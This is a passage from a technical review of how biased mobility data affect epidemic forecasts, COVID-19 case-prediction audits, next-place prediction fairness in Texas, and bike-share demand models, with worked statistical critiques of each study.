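Pooling data from several operators is a sensible way to fill geographic gaps, because one operator may have many users in a region that another misses. Merging different kinds of data is harder. *Comparing and integrating human mobility data sources for measles transmission modeling* describes an attempt to do this in Zambia with one operator's records, Facebook data, a national household survey and a small travel survey. The operator's users never exceeded 10.5% of the population, and the travel survey covered 3,577 people in only two of the 115 districts.

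The researchers simulated a year of measles spreading from ten infections in Lusaka. The disease reached 35% of districts with the phone data, 42% with Facebook's and 98% with the travel survey. The last figure would justify a nationwide vaccination campaign, while the others would support a targeted one. The survey could include people without phones, but its figure is not necessarily the most accurate, because people tend to forget short trips and report long ones, and the model had to extend the pattern from two districts to the whole country.

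To combine the sources, the researchers separated the chance that someone leaves a district from the choice of destination. For destinations, they fitted a gravity model to one source, used it as the starting estimate, and revised it with data from another. The phone data dominated whenever they were included, because this method weights each source in inverse proportion to its variance. Suppose phone records put the share of travellers at 8%, with a standard error of 0.1 points, and a survey puts it at 4%, with a standard error of 1 point. The phone estimate gets 100 times the weight, and the combined figure is 7.96%. If phone owners travel more than other people, that figure is too high for the whole population, despite its small standard error.

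The study averaged the chance of leaving across all four sources, using a method that allows for real differences between them, so the large sources dominated less. In forecasts using these averages, the disease reached less than 40% of districts whichever source supplied the destinations. Averaging gives a single estimate but doesn't show which source was wrong.

The household survey was more useful for correcting the phone data. It asked people with and without phones whether they had travelled overnight, and the researchers used the difference to adjust the phone data. This lowered the estimated chance of leaving by 12% in the median district. A similar adjustment for internet use lowered the estimate from Facebook data by 39%. Averaging treats the survey and the phone records as competing measurements of the same thing, but only the survey covers people without phones. The adjustment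 assumes that this operator's customers differ from everyone else in the same way that phone owners differ from people without phones.

Pooling data from several operators cannot correct a bias that they all share. Young children rarely have phones, and adults who travel are not typical of adults in general. In *Nonrepresentativeness of Human Mobility Data and its Impact on Modeling Dynamics* (2024), Liu, Holme and colleagues used data on 318 million phone users in China and found that people in their twenties and thirties made up 59% of adult travellers between cities but only 36% of adults. When they replaced the census age mix in an epidemic model with that of travellers, the peak fell from 1,521 to 521 daily infections per million people and its date shifted by 46 days. The error in a real forecast would probably be much smaller, because their second simulation gave the entire population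 the travellers' age mix, while a spatial model would apply it only to the people who carry infection between cities.

An agency that can get only one operator's records can still test how much its forecast depends on them. Chin and colleagues suggest varying the share of people who stay in their area and adding travel on routes where the records contain none. The three operators in their study give a plausible range for that share, from 86% to 97%. If the predicted outbreak reaches the same districts first across that range, the agency has some reason to send supplies there.

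## COVID-19 case forecasts for US counties

Unlike the epidemic simulations in the last two sections, a case forecast can rely on a county's past cases where its mobility data are poor, so it can still be accurate. *Data-Driven Decision-Making for Societal Systems* (Abrar, 2026) presents two University of Maryland studies that examined this in practice. The first compares forecasts made with and without mobility data. The second audits forecasts that research teams sent to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a repository used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

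Both Maryland studies start from the concern that predictions will be worse for people whom phone data cover poorly, such as the older and non-white voters in the North Carolina audit. *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models* (2022) had already stated this hypothesis and explained that it is hard to test directly because data companies do not disclose which groups their panels include. Both studies look for the effects of coverage in the forecasts rather than measuring coverage itself.

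### Adding mobility data to a forecast

Abrar describes nine datasets from Apple, Google, Descartes Labs and SafeGraph, though the results include a tenth, SafeGraph's data on trips within each county. The data run from 18 March to 30 November 2020, before vaccines became available. Apple's data measured driving, Google's measured visits to workplaces, and Descartes Labs' measured how far people travelled in a day. SafeGraph's data also covered trips between counties and visits to four kinds of places, including restaurants and schools. Google had complete data for only 990 counties, while SafeGraph had complete data for more than 3,000.

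For each county, Abrar fitted a linear regression that predicts reported cases from the number reported 1, 7, 14, 21 or 28 days earlier. Abrar also fitted an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own recent values and forecast errors. Abrar then refitted both models with movement data from ten days before the predicted date, to allow for incubation. An ARIMA model with outside data added is called ARIMAX. Abrar scored each model by the correlation between predicted and reported cases, and calculated the gain from mobility data as the score with it minus the score without it.

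The ten-day rule may have inflated the accuracy of the longer forecasts. If Abrar applied it at every horizon, a 28-day forecast used movement data recorded 18 days after the forecast date, which a real forecaster would not have.

Even so, mobility data improved the forecasts in at most 60% of counties. Half of the counties that improved gained no more than 0.1 in correlation, and in most comparisons three-quarters gained less than 0.3. Next-day forecasts barely changed because their median correlation was already 0.9 or more. The largest gains came at 21 and 28 days. Without mobility data, those forecasts were almost useless, with median correlations between −0.21 and 0.21, so a gain of 0.1 would still leave a typical forecast poor.

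Mobility data with no predictive value could produce similar figures. If adding it changed each county's correlation by a random amount, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.15, half the counties would improve, with a median gain of 0.10. Refitting the models with shuffled mobility data would show how much of the gain is due to chance. *Systematic analysis of the effectiveness of adding human mobility data* (2024), another paper from the University of Maryland, found that mobility data helped only for about the first two months of the test period.

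### Which counties gained more

Abrar regressed the gains on each county's race, ethnicity, income, age and rurality, and on every pairwise product of these characteristics. Abrar ran 40 regressions, one for each combination of ten datasets, two models and two training windows (a long one and a sliding one of 60 days). The table counts the regressions in which each characteristic's own coefficient was statistically significant.

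| County characteristic | Smaller gains | Larger gains |
|---|---|---|
| More Hispanic residents | 10 | 0 |
| More residents over 65 | 10 | 0 |
| More rural | 7 | 3 |
| More Black residents | 5 | 4 |
| Lower income | 3 | 9 |

Abrar concludes that gains were smaller in counties with more Black, Hispanic, low-income or rural residents. The coefficients support this fairly well for Hispanic residents, less well for rural ones and hardly at all for Black residents. Low income usually went with larger gains on its own, and with smaller gains mainly in combination with other characteristics. For example, in the linear regressions trained on the long window, the product of low income and Hispanic share had a significantly negative coefficient for seven of the ten datasets.

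In the same set of regressions, the one for SafeGraph's flows into each county had coefficients of −0.051 for Black residents, −0.035 for Hispanic residents, −0.036 for rurality and +0.035 for low income. Its intercept, roughly the gain in an average county that improved, was 0.07. But it explained only 2.2% of the variation in gains, and none of the 40 regressions explained more than 7.5%. The 40 results are also not independent, since seven of the ten datasets come from SafeGraph's panel.

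The regressions also leave out every county where mobility data made the forecast worse. Suppose mobility data improve forecasts in eight of ten mostly Hispanic counties by 0.1 each and in two of ten mostly white counties by 0.2 each, and worsen them in the rest. The regression would find smaller gains in the mostly Hispanic counties, even though forecasts improved in four times as many of those counties as mostly white ones.

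Low coverage alone is also an unlikely cause of the smaller gains. The data from SafeGraph, Google and Descartes Labs measured change from a period before the pandemic. If a panel records a constant share c of the visits in a county, then

(c × V_t) / (c × V_0) = V_t / V_0

where V_t is the true number of visits on day t and V_0 is the number before the pandemic. A panel that covers 2% of visits gives the same ratio on average as one that covers 10%. Poor sampling can still do harm if there are so few devices that the ratio jumps about, or if the people in the panel changed their habits differently from everyone else. The study tests neither possibility.

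Differences in gains between counties may come from errors in the case data, not only from the mobility data. Abrar rules this out because the errors affect the forecasts with and without mobility data alike, but they also reduce the measured gain. Suppose a forecast has a correlation of 0.4 with true infections, and mobility data raise it to 0.6. If reported cases have a correlation of only 0.5 with infections, and the reporting errors are unrelated to the forecasts, the measured correlations are 0.2 and 0.3. The gain falls from 0.2 to 0.1 even though the mobility data are just as good. Counties with poor testing would therefore appear to benefit less. The study can show that a county's gain comes from adding mobility data, because only those data differ between the two versions of each forecast, but it cannot show that a smaller gain is due to who is missing from the panel.

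### The Forecast Hub audit

The second study examined forecasts that officials could use. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the Hub in April 2020, and more than 90 teams sent it forecasts. Each week the Hub combined these into an ensemble, which the CDC posted on its website. For most of the period, the main ensemble was the median of the teams' forecasts, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*.

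*Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 36 models across 3,067 counties from July 2020 to October 2022. One of the models was COVID-LSTM, a neural network described in *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence* (Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh, 2021). Two of its ten inputs came from case counts, two from weather records, and six from Facebook data on people's movements and the social ties between counties. If Facebook users in a county move differently from its other residents, those six inputs introduce error into the model.

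Each forecast in the audit consists of seven quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is a number of cases that the model gives a 90% chance of not exceeding. Abrar and colleagues scored the quantiles by pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a predicted value f and an actual value y, the standard definition is

L = τ × (y − f) if y ≥ f

L = (1 − τ) × (f − y) if y < f

If the 0.9 quantile is 100 cases, the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 when 120 cases occur and 0.1 × 20 = 2 when 80 occur. The paper's formula reverses the sign of the first line, presumably by mistake. The researchers averaged the loss over the seven quantiles and divided it by the county's population. They then dropped the largest 1% of values and took the square root to limit the influence of extreme errors.

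No one made separate forecasts for each racial group, so the audit relates a county's error to the make-up of its population:

log(expected √loss) = α + β_H × Hispanic share + β_B × Black share + β_A × Asian share + controls

The white share is the reference. The controls include state, forecast horizon, pandemic phase, model type, the share of residents over 65 and some health conditions. A second regression replaces race with three levels of urbanisation.

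The paper reports that errors rise by 21.6% for every 1% increase in a county's Hispanic population. That cannot be right, because a county that was 50% Hispanic would then have more than 17,000 times the error of one with no Hispanic residents. The researchers probably coded the shares from 0 to 1, in which case 21.6% is the difference between an entirely Hispanic county and an entirely white one. The error would then differ by about 4% between counties that are 10% and 30% Hispanic, and the loss itself would differ by about 8%.

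By the same reading, errors were 2.4% lower in an entirely Black county and 48.5% lower in an entirely Asian one. The second figure is a large extrapolation, because only a third of the counties were more than 1% Asian. Compared with large metropolitan counties, errors were 2.7% higher in small and medium metropolitan counties and 6.5% higher in small-town and rural ones.

The statistical uncertainty is larger than the paper suggests. The regression treats 1.5 million forecasts as independent, but they come from only 3,067 counties, with about 500 forecasts each. In the worst case, where all of a county's errors are alike, the true standard errors would be about 22 times as large as reported. The Hispanic gap would still be distinguishable from zero, but the difference for Black residents would not.

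The audit leaves out Florida and Connecticut, which lacked usable data. It also excludes Native American residents because most counties had too few.

### Models with and without mobility data

If biased mobility data made the forecasts less fair, the gaps should be wider among models that use such data. Abrar and colleagues tested this by letting the effects of race and urbanisation differ between models with and without mobility data, and report the full results. The first three rows of the table compare an entirely Hispanic, Black or Asian county with an entirely white one, and the last two compare other counties with large metropolitan ones.

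| | All models | Without mobility data | With mobility data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | +21.6% | +31.2% | +18.5% |
| Black | −2.4% | +6.8% | −5.1% |
| Asian | −48.5% | −64.9% | −42.9% |
| Small and medium metropolitan | +2.7% | +5.6% | +1.7% |
| Small-town and rural | +6.5% | +8.8% | +5.8% |

Every gap was narrower among the models that used mobility data. The excess error in Hispanic counties was 12.7 percentage points smaller. Errors in Black counties went from slightly higher than in white counties to slightly lower, so that gap mostly reversed rather than shrank. Forecasts for Asian counties were still more accurate than those for white counties, but by a smaller margin. This is an improvement in error parity, even though forecasts for Asian counties became worse relative to those for white counties.

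The gap for Hispanic residents narrowed mostly because errors fell in Hispanic counties, and less because forecasts got worse in white ones. Overall, models with mobility data had errors only 0.4% lower than models without it. Given the racial make-up of the average county, this implies errors roughly 1% higher in an entirely white county and 9% lower in an entirely Hispanic one.

It is much less clear that mobility data caused the narrowing, because the audit did not run the same models with and without them. It compared 19 models that used mobility data with about a dozen that did not, and the two groups also differed in other ways. For instance, all four deep-learning models used mobility data. The gap for Hispanic counties was 19.3% among deep-learning models and 23.5% among compartmental models, which simulate how people move between stages of infection. The regression adjusts for differences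 in overall accuracy between types of model, but not for differences in fairness, so an advantage of deep learning may appear as an effect of mobility data.

The timing of forecasts could have a similar effect. In the first phase, during the summer of 2020, errors were 101.8% higher in Hispanic counties than in white ones, but during the Omicron wave they were 8.2% lower. Not every model covered the whole period; the Hub's weighted ensemble, for example, began only in February 2021. If the models without mobility data supplied more of the early forecasts, they would look less fair for that reason alone.

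The label "mobility data" is also broad. Five of the 19 models, all variants from one team, used census data on travel, which have none of the sampling problems of phone data. Only 12 of the 19 have a named source such as Google, Facebook or SafeGraph. The audit therefore provides no evidence that phone data widened the gaps, but it cannot establish that phone data narrowed them.

### Reported cases and county size

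The audit measures errors against reported cases, which are themselves biased. Abrar and colleagues note that Latino communities had less access to tests and that rural areas tested less, and they suggest that poor case data could explain the larger errors in both. But under-testing can raise or lower the measured error. If testing in a county starts and stops, reported cases fluctuate and become harder to predict. If a county instead detects half of its infections every week, its reported numbers and the typical error per resident are both half as large, so its forecasts would appear more accurate than those for a fully tested county. The researchers also mention errors in patients' recorded race, but these would not change a county's total.

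If mobility data do help in Hispanic counties, poor testing could be the reason. Irregular testing distorts the case counts, and a model that relies only on past cases is exposed to all of that distortion. Movement records do not depend on how many tests a county carried out. They could therefore add the most information where case counts are least reliable, even if the phone panel under-records the people who live there.

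Differences in infection rates are another possible cause, because the score is an error per resident. Suppose two counties of 100,000 people have 500 and 1,000 cases in a week, and the forecast for each is 10% too low. The errors are 50 and 100 cases, so the second county's forecast appears twice as bad. Infection rates differed between racial groups during the pandemic, and the regression does not control for the number of cases in each county. The larger error may still matter to an official allocating hospital beds, but it is not evidence that the model works less well in the second county.

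Small counties are harder to predict by this measure even with perfect data. In a county of 10,000 people with 10 expected cases a week, a forecast will typically be off by about 3 cases through chance, or 32 per 100,000 residents. In a county of a million with 1,000 expected cases, it will be off by about 32, or 3 per 100,000. The regression on race does not control for county size or urbanisation. Since Asian residents are concentrated in metropolitan areas, part of their apparent advantage is probably due to county size. The direction of this effect is harder to guess for Hispanic residents, who live both in big cities and in small farming counties.

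Because of the ecological inference problem, a larger error in mostly Hispanic counties does not show that the models predicted infections less accurately among Hispanic residents than among white residents of the same counties.

The forecasts would not have been useful even if their errors had been equal across groups. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. In the audit, longer forecasts were fairer by the standard of error parity but less accurate. The Hispanic gap fell from 29.8% for forecasts one week ahead to 16.8% for four weeks ahead, while overall errors rose by 30%.

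The two Maryland studies' seemingly conflicting results for Hispanic counties can both be right. The first found smaller gains from mobility data in these counties, and the second found a narrower gap in errors. But the first looked only at counties where forecasts improved, and it scored the forecasts by correlation, which is unaffected by their overall level. A forecast that is always half the true number has a perfect correlation of 1 but a large pinball loss. To test the effect of sampling, researchers could take counties with good phone coverage, delete devices until the panel resembles that of a poorly covered county, and refit the same model. Any loss of accuracy would come from the sample, since the case data and the model would be unchanged.

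## Predicting where people go next in Texas

A county forecast adds up thousands of people, so it can be accurate even if some of them leave few records. A model that predicts where one person will go next has little to work from when that person's records are sparse. In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited such a model for differences in accuracy between racial and ethnic groups in Texas, and tried to narrow them by choosing whose data to collect. Advertisers, navigation services and planners use these predictions. Lower accuracy can mean worse route suggestions for a person, but also less precise targeting by advertisers.

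### The data and the model

A location analytics firm collected the GPS data through phone apps from a panel of about 4.9 million users between 1 January and 15 April 2021. The data include visits to more than 530,000 points of interest. Each user had between 1 and 2,625 recorded visits, with an average of 67, or between four and five a week. The researchers inferred where users lived from their night-time locations and assigned each home to a ZIP Code Tabulation Area, the Census Bureau's approximation of a postal ZIP area.

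The model, MetaPath2Vec, starts from a network that links each user to every place they have visited. It takes random walks through the network, going from a user to a place they visited, then to another visitor of that place, then to another place that visitor went, and so on. It gives every user and place a set of coordinates, and adjusts the coordinates until users and places that often appear close together on the walks have similar ones. For each user, the model predicts the 20 places whose coordinates are nearest to the user's.

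Suppose Ana and Ben go to the same gym and supermarket, and Ana also goes to a bakery. Many walks will pass from Ben through Ana to the bakery, so the bakery's coordinates end up near Ben's and the model may predict that he will go there. The model can therefore make poor predictions for Ben because he has few recorded visits, or because the data include few people who move like him.

A prediction counts as correct if the user visits at least one of the 20 places in the following week. This measure favours people with more recorded visits. If each place a user visits has a 10% chance of being among the 20, a user with three recorded places that week has a 27% chance of a correct prediction (1 − 0.9³), while a user with six has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶), even though the model is equally good for both. If phones record one group's visits less fully, the measure alone will produce an accuracy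 gap.

### Accuracy by group

The panel has no information on race, so Kumar and colleagues relied on area-based labels. They estimated the accuracy for group g as

z_g = Σ_r (a_r × n_r × p_gr) / Σ_r (n_r × p_gr)

where a_r is the model's accuracy in area r, n_r is the number of users who live there, and p_gr is the group's census share of the area's population. They calculated it once with ZIP areas and once with counties, for the four groups that make up 96% of the state's population.

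| Areas used | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black | Total disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP areas | 0.390 | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.335 | 0.174 |
| Counties | 0.383 | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.102 |

The last column is the sum of the differences between all six pairs of groups. For ZIP areas, that is

0.035 + 0.044 + 0.055 + 0.009 + 0.020 + 0.011 = 0.174

The paper calls this sum the total demographic parity violation, but the sum compares accuracy between groups, so it measures departures from error parity. It also looks larger than any gap a user would experience because, with four groups, it always equals three times the widest gap plus the gap between the middle two, here 3 × 0.055 + 0.009.

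The paper's summary mentions an accuracy difference of up to 15%, which is a relative figure. Accuracy is 14% lower for Black users than for White users, or equivalently 16% higher for White users. The absolute gap is 5.5 percentage points, with the model right for 39 of every 100 White users and 33 or 34 of every 100 Black users. With county-level data, the gap shrinks to 3.2 points because a county average hides differences between neighbourhoods.

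### Differences within an area

The formula assumes that the panel is a random sample of each area's residents and that the model is equally accurate for every group within an area. Both assumptions are doubtful. Den Nijs and colleagues found that some users were recorded much more than others in ten cities, three of them in Texas (Houston, San Antonio and Dallas), and much of that inequality was probably between neighbours.

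An invented example shows how much depends on the second assumption. Two areas have 1,000 users each. The first is 80% White and 20% Black, and the model is right for 40% of users there. The second is 40% White and 60% Black, and the model is right for 30%. All four rows of the table fit these figures exactly.

| Assumption | White accuracy | Black accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups equal within each area | 36.7% | 32.5% | 4.2 points |
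| White users 5 points higher within each area | 38.3% | 30.0% | 8.3 points |
| Black users 5 points higher within each area | 35.0% | 35.0% | None |
| Each group's accuracy the same in both areas | 45.0% | 20.0% | 25 points |

The first row is the audit's assumption. The last is close to an assumption about movement patterns in *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision*. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove there that if each group behaves the same way in every area, and the areas' populations differ enough in make-up, an analyst can work out each group's average from area averages. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for accuracy, which probably depends on both where and how people live. The Texas gap is therefore evidence that the model works less well in areas where more Black people live, but it could be much larger or smaller than the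 difference between Black and White users.

### Choosing whose data to collect

Many attempts to make mobility models fairer add a fairness penalty to the training objective, as the next section describes. Kumar and colleagues changed only the training data. They imagined a developer who buys data in batches and can choose which group each new user comes from.

To label users, they developed a form of clustering with fixed group sizes. Ordinary k-means clustering assigns each user to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. The new version adds a charge λ_g for joining cluster g:

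cost = (distance to the centre of g)² + λ_g

The penalty rises while the cluster is larger than the group's census share and falls while it is smaller. The algorithm tries all 24 ways of matching the four census shares to the four clusters and keeps the one that gives the tightest clusters. Each cluster gets the label of the group whose share it was matched to, such as "Hispanic".

The developer then draws new users with weights

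w_g ∝ [z_g × (x_g + 1)]^−β

where z_g is the model's current accuracy for the group, x_g is the number of its members already in the training data, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model is right for 50% of group A, which has supplied 79 users, and for 40% of group B, which has supplied 19. The products in the brackets are 0.5 × 80 = 40 and 0.4 × 20 = 8. With β = 1, the weights are 1/40 and 1/8, so any remaining member of B is five times as likely to be drawn as any remaining member of A. If 800 members of A and 200 of B remain, B supplies 56% of the next draws. With β = 0 it would supply 20%, its share of the remaining users, and with β = 2 it would supply 86%.

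The main experiment used β = 100. With this value, the developer draws almost only from the group with the smallest product until the products even out, so the number of users from each group becomes inversely proportional to the model's accuracy for that group. Given the accuracies in the experiment, 10,000 draws with MetaPath2Vec would include about 2,350 White, 2,500 Hispanic, 2,600 Asian and 2,550 Black users, which is nearly the same as a fixed quota of 2,500 per group. The researchers compared different values of β but not a fixed quota, so it is unclear whether the accuracy term in the formula improves the results.

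### Results in Tarrant County

The researchers ran the experiment in Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth, because training repeatedly on the whole state would have taken too much computing. They describe the county as representative, but they chose it for its large population and large accuracy differences, which leave more for a remedy to correct. The county data contain 170,000 trajectories and 39,000 places. In each of ten rounds, the researchers added 1,000 users and retrained the model from scratch. They repeated the procedure ten times.

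They also tested a transformer, a neural network that takes a person's visits in order and predicts the next one. The table gives both models' accuracy after the last round, in per cent, and total disparity, in percentage points.

| | MetaPath2Vec, β = 0 | MetaPath2Vec, β = 100 | Transformer, β = 0 | Transformer, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.6 | 52.3 | 29.9 | 29.7 |
| Hispanic | 48.8 | 49.3 | 27.9 | 28.0 |
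| Asian | 45.0 | 47.4 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
| Black | 46.4 | 48.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Overall | 50.1 | 50.5 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Total disparity | 25.2 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 19.6 |

With MetaPath2Vec, total disparity fell by 37% and the widest gap between two groups narrowed from 7.6 to 4.9 points. Most of this came from better predictions for the Asian and Black clusters, while the White cluster lost only 0.3 points. With the transformer, total disparity fell by 8% and the widest gap narrowed by half a point. The reductions were larger in the early rounds, up to 50% for MetaPath2Vec and 30% for the transformer. Overall accuracy was slightly lower at first, but the difference disappeared by the fourth round.

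Kumar and colleagues suggest that MetaPath2Vec benefited more because it is the stronger predictor. It may also have benefited more because it bases predictions on people who visit the same places, so adding similar users helps directly. The transformer may depend more on each person's own sequence of visits.

The method helps only developers who cannot collect or process everyone's data, because the order in which people are added stops mattering once the whole pool is in the training set. The statewide model already used the full panel, so the method could not have closed the gap that the audit found unless the developer discarded data or bought more.

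### What the clusters represent

The experiment measured gaps between clusters of people who move in similar ways, but nobody has verified that these clusters correspond to racial groups. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters' racial labels are no substitute for real demographic data. As evidence for the labels, they report that the clusters match census proportions across ZIP areas and that predictions were most accurate for the White and Hispanic clusters, as in the statewide audit.

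The algorithm is designed to make the sizes match, so the match is weak evidence that the clusters reflect users' race. The similar ranking is also weak evidence, because random labels could produce it. If someone randomly assigned racial labels to the users in each ZIP area, in proportion to the census, the expected accuracy for each label would equal z_g in the audit's formula. Asking a sample of users for their race and comparing their answers with the clusters would test whether the two match.

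Research on other traits suggests the match might be poor. Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, linked a week of movement records for 5,000 residents of Shenzhen, China, to their age, gender, occupation and income. When they tried to predict these traits from movement, the model scored 0.71 for above-median income but only 0.55 to 0.56 for gender, being 40 or older and having a white-collar job. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, describe such relationships as often weak, noisy and dependent on context. Neither study tested race, which may be easier to detect in a segregated US county because people make many visits near home.

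Assigning the labels also requires data that the developer would not yet have. The sampling method assumes that the developer sees a user's movements only after choosing that user, but the clustering uses everyone's movements to assign the labels. Choosing users by home area would avoid this problem if the seller disclosed those areas in advance.

### Causes other than sampling

The paper attributes the disparity to the underlying dataset but does not report how many users or visits each group contributed. Some evidence supports this explanation, as the model was generally less accurate in sparsely populated western Texas than in the north-east, where the data were more plentiful. The Shenzhen study shows the effect of a short record more directly, because it varied the record length for the same 1,000 people. When OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 picked each person's next stop from 100 candidates,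 its first choice was right 5.6% of the time with no records from earlier days and 18.5% of the time with six days of them.

Some evidence also suggests that the mix of people in the training data matters. *Latent patterns of urban mixing in mobility analysis across five global cities* (2026) found that models trained on a single income group lost 2–7% of their accuracy with some inputs and 12–19% with others when applied to other groups. Those models predicted how much people of different incomes mix, though, not where a person goes next.

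Predictions were often more accurate in the suburbs around Dallas and Houston than in the city centres, where data were plentiful, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues think centres are harder to predict because so many places lie close together. Suppose a woman picks a restaurant at random, in a suburb with 15 restaurants or in a centre with 60. A list of 20 predictions can include every restaurant in the suburb but only a third of those in the centre, however much data the model has on her neighbours.

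The Shenzhen results are consistent with that explanation. Without distances in the prompt, GPT-5.5 was right 29% of the time when the wrong candidates were near the person's current location, and 42% when they were popular places, most of which were far away. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as how many kinds of place they contained.

If more Black and Asian Texans live in dense centres, part of the racial gap arises because prediction is harder there. Comparing groups only among areas with a similar density of places would help to separate this part of the gap from the rest, but the audit did not do so.

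### Other evidence on who is harder to predict

Kumar and colleagues describe their work as the first fairness audit of large-scale next-place prediction for individuals. *Analyzing movement predictability using human attributes and behavioral patterns* (Solomon, Livne and colleagues, 2021) had already found that accuracy varied with people's demographic attributes and the characteristics of their trajectories. The Texas audit added a comparison by race, though the race labels were inferred.

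An older study led by the physicist Chaoming Song seems to point the other way. It found no significant differences in predictability by age, gender or urban versus rural location, according to Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows*. But the study estimated how well an ideal method could predict someone's location hour by hour, and people spend many hours in one place. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) explains that predicting the next move is much harder, partly because people keep going to new places. In Shenzhen, GPT-5.5 correctly predicted only 0.4% of first-time destinations, less than the 1% expected from guessing.

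Li, Hong and colleagues avoided the problem of inferred labels by using data from smartphone users who reported their own age and gender. They trained a separate next-place model for each of eight age and gender groups in Virginia and in California. Accuracy ranged from 52.1% for women over 50 to 63.8% for women under 30 in Virginia, and from 55.4% for women in their forties to 65.7% for women under 30 in California. In both states, the models were more accurate for women than for men below age 40 and less accurate for women above it. Averaged over the four age groups, the difference between men and women was only about half a percentage point, so an audit by gender alone would have missed the pattern. The estimates are rough because Virginia's test set had fewer than 50 people per group on average. The researchers did not compare racial groups.

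Models that predict total flows also fit some people better than others. *Disentangling individual-level from location-based income uncovers socioeconomic preferential mobility* (2024) tested the radiation model, a formula that estimates trips between areas, as the gravity model does. The model matched the trips of middle-income and middle-aged people best and did poorly for low-income and young people, especially on trips outside their routine.

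Language models raise a different concern, because a developer can add a person's race or gender to the prompt. Wu and Wang (2024), in *Popular LLMs Amplify Race and Gender Disparities in Human Mobility*, gave GPT-4o a first name, a race and a gender, and asked which of four places the person had most likely visited. When two of the places suggested wealth and two suggested poverty, it chose a wealthy place for 95% of White men and 33% of Black men. For another set of places, it chose career-related ones six times as often for White men as for White women. In a national travel survey, the share of trips made for work was only 1.4 times as high for White men as for White women. The prompts included no movement history, so the experiment shows stereotyping but doesn't measure how accurate the predictions would be for real people.

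In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026), language models also recommended different venues depending on the user's stated income, age or gender. Eight of the 13 significant differences remained when the researchers also stated the user's budget, so assumptions about what people could afford do not fully explain them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether personal details make next-place predictions more accurate. Adding a person's true age, gender, occupation and income changed GPT-5.5's first choice in 28% of cases but did not detectably improve accuracy. Substituting another person's details lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 15.0%. A developer in that setting would lose little accuracy by leaving personal details out, although the model could still infer some information about income from the movements.

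## Demand forecasts for bike-share and ride-hailing

Bike-share and ride-hailing companies forecast how many trips will start in each part of a city over the next hour, which doesn't require predicting where each person will go next. They use these forecasts to truck bikes from quiet areas to busy ones and to direct drivers towards expected customers. Over months and years, forecasts also influence where bike-share operators build new stations.

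The models learn from records of past trips, which don't capture demand in areas where no vehicles were available. *FairST* (Yan and Howe, 2019), an early study of fairness in these forecasts, used bike pickups as a stand-in for demand because data on true demand were unavailable. A follow-up, *Fairness-Aware Demand Prediction for New Mobility* (Yan and Howe, 2020), warned that low ridership in poor Black neighbourhoods does not necessarily mean low demand.

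Access bias and data generation bias cause datasets to omit trips that people made. Unserved demand is a separate problem, because an operator's records can include every ride its customers took and still lack the rides that people wanted but could not take.

### When vehicles follow recorded trips

Suppose two areas each have 100 residents who would like to cycle every day. The operator has 100 bikes and puts 60 in area A and 40 in area B, which gives a resident a 60% chance of finding a bike in A and a 40% chance in B. Unreliable service discourages people, so suppose only 60 residents of A and 40 of B look for one. Then 36 people ride in A (60% of 60) and 16 in B (40% of 40). Each month, the operator divides the bikes in proportion to the previous month's rides.

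| Month | Bikes in A | Bikes in B | Daily riders in A | Daily riders in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 36 | 16 |
| 2 | 69 | 31 | 48 | 10 |
| 3 | 83 | 17 | 69 | 3 |

By the third month, area B has almost no riders, even though as many people want to cycle there as in area A. The operator may not notice a problem, because total ridership has risen from 52 to 72 a day.

The gap grows here because more people look for a bike when the supply is better. If all 100 residents of each area looked every day, A would record 60 rides and B 40, and the split would stay the same from month to month. If A had more bikes than people who wanted one, some would stand idle and the split would move back towards equal shares. Yan and Howe warned of a feedback loop in 2019, and later researchers have repeated the warning, but their experiments cover at most one round of placement and do not show how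 often real cities resemble the example in the table.

### What a fairness penalty does

Kumar and colleagues' remedy in Texas changed whose data the developer collected. A fairness penalty leaves the data alone and changes the training objective:

training loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ. At zero, the model simply fits the records. As λ rises, the model accepts larger errors in exchange for a smaller gap. (FairMobi-Net, a model that generates artificial movement data, also has a penalty of this kind.)

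Suppose two areas of equal population record 12 and 6 rides an hour. The error is the mean squared error, and the gap is the difference between the two predictions. If the model lowers the first prediction by d and raises the second by d, the loss is

d² + λ × (6 − 2d)

which is smallest when d = λ. With λ = 1, the model predicts 11 and 7 rides. With λ = 3 it predicts 9 for both, and raising λ further changes nothing.

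As with demographic parity in general, the records alone cannot show whether predicting 9 rides in each area is a better forecast. The penalty also only moves predicted rides from one area to the other, leaving the total at 18. If people in each area want 12 rides but the second area has too few vehicles, the forecast is now too low for both.

### Equal predictions per resident in Seattle and Austin

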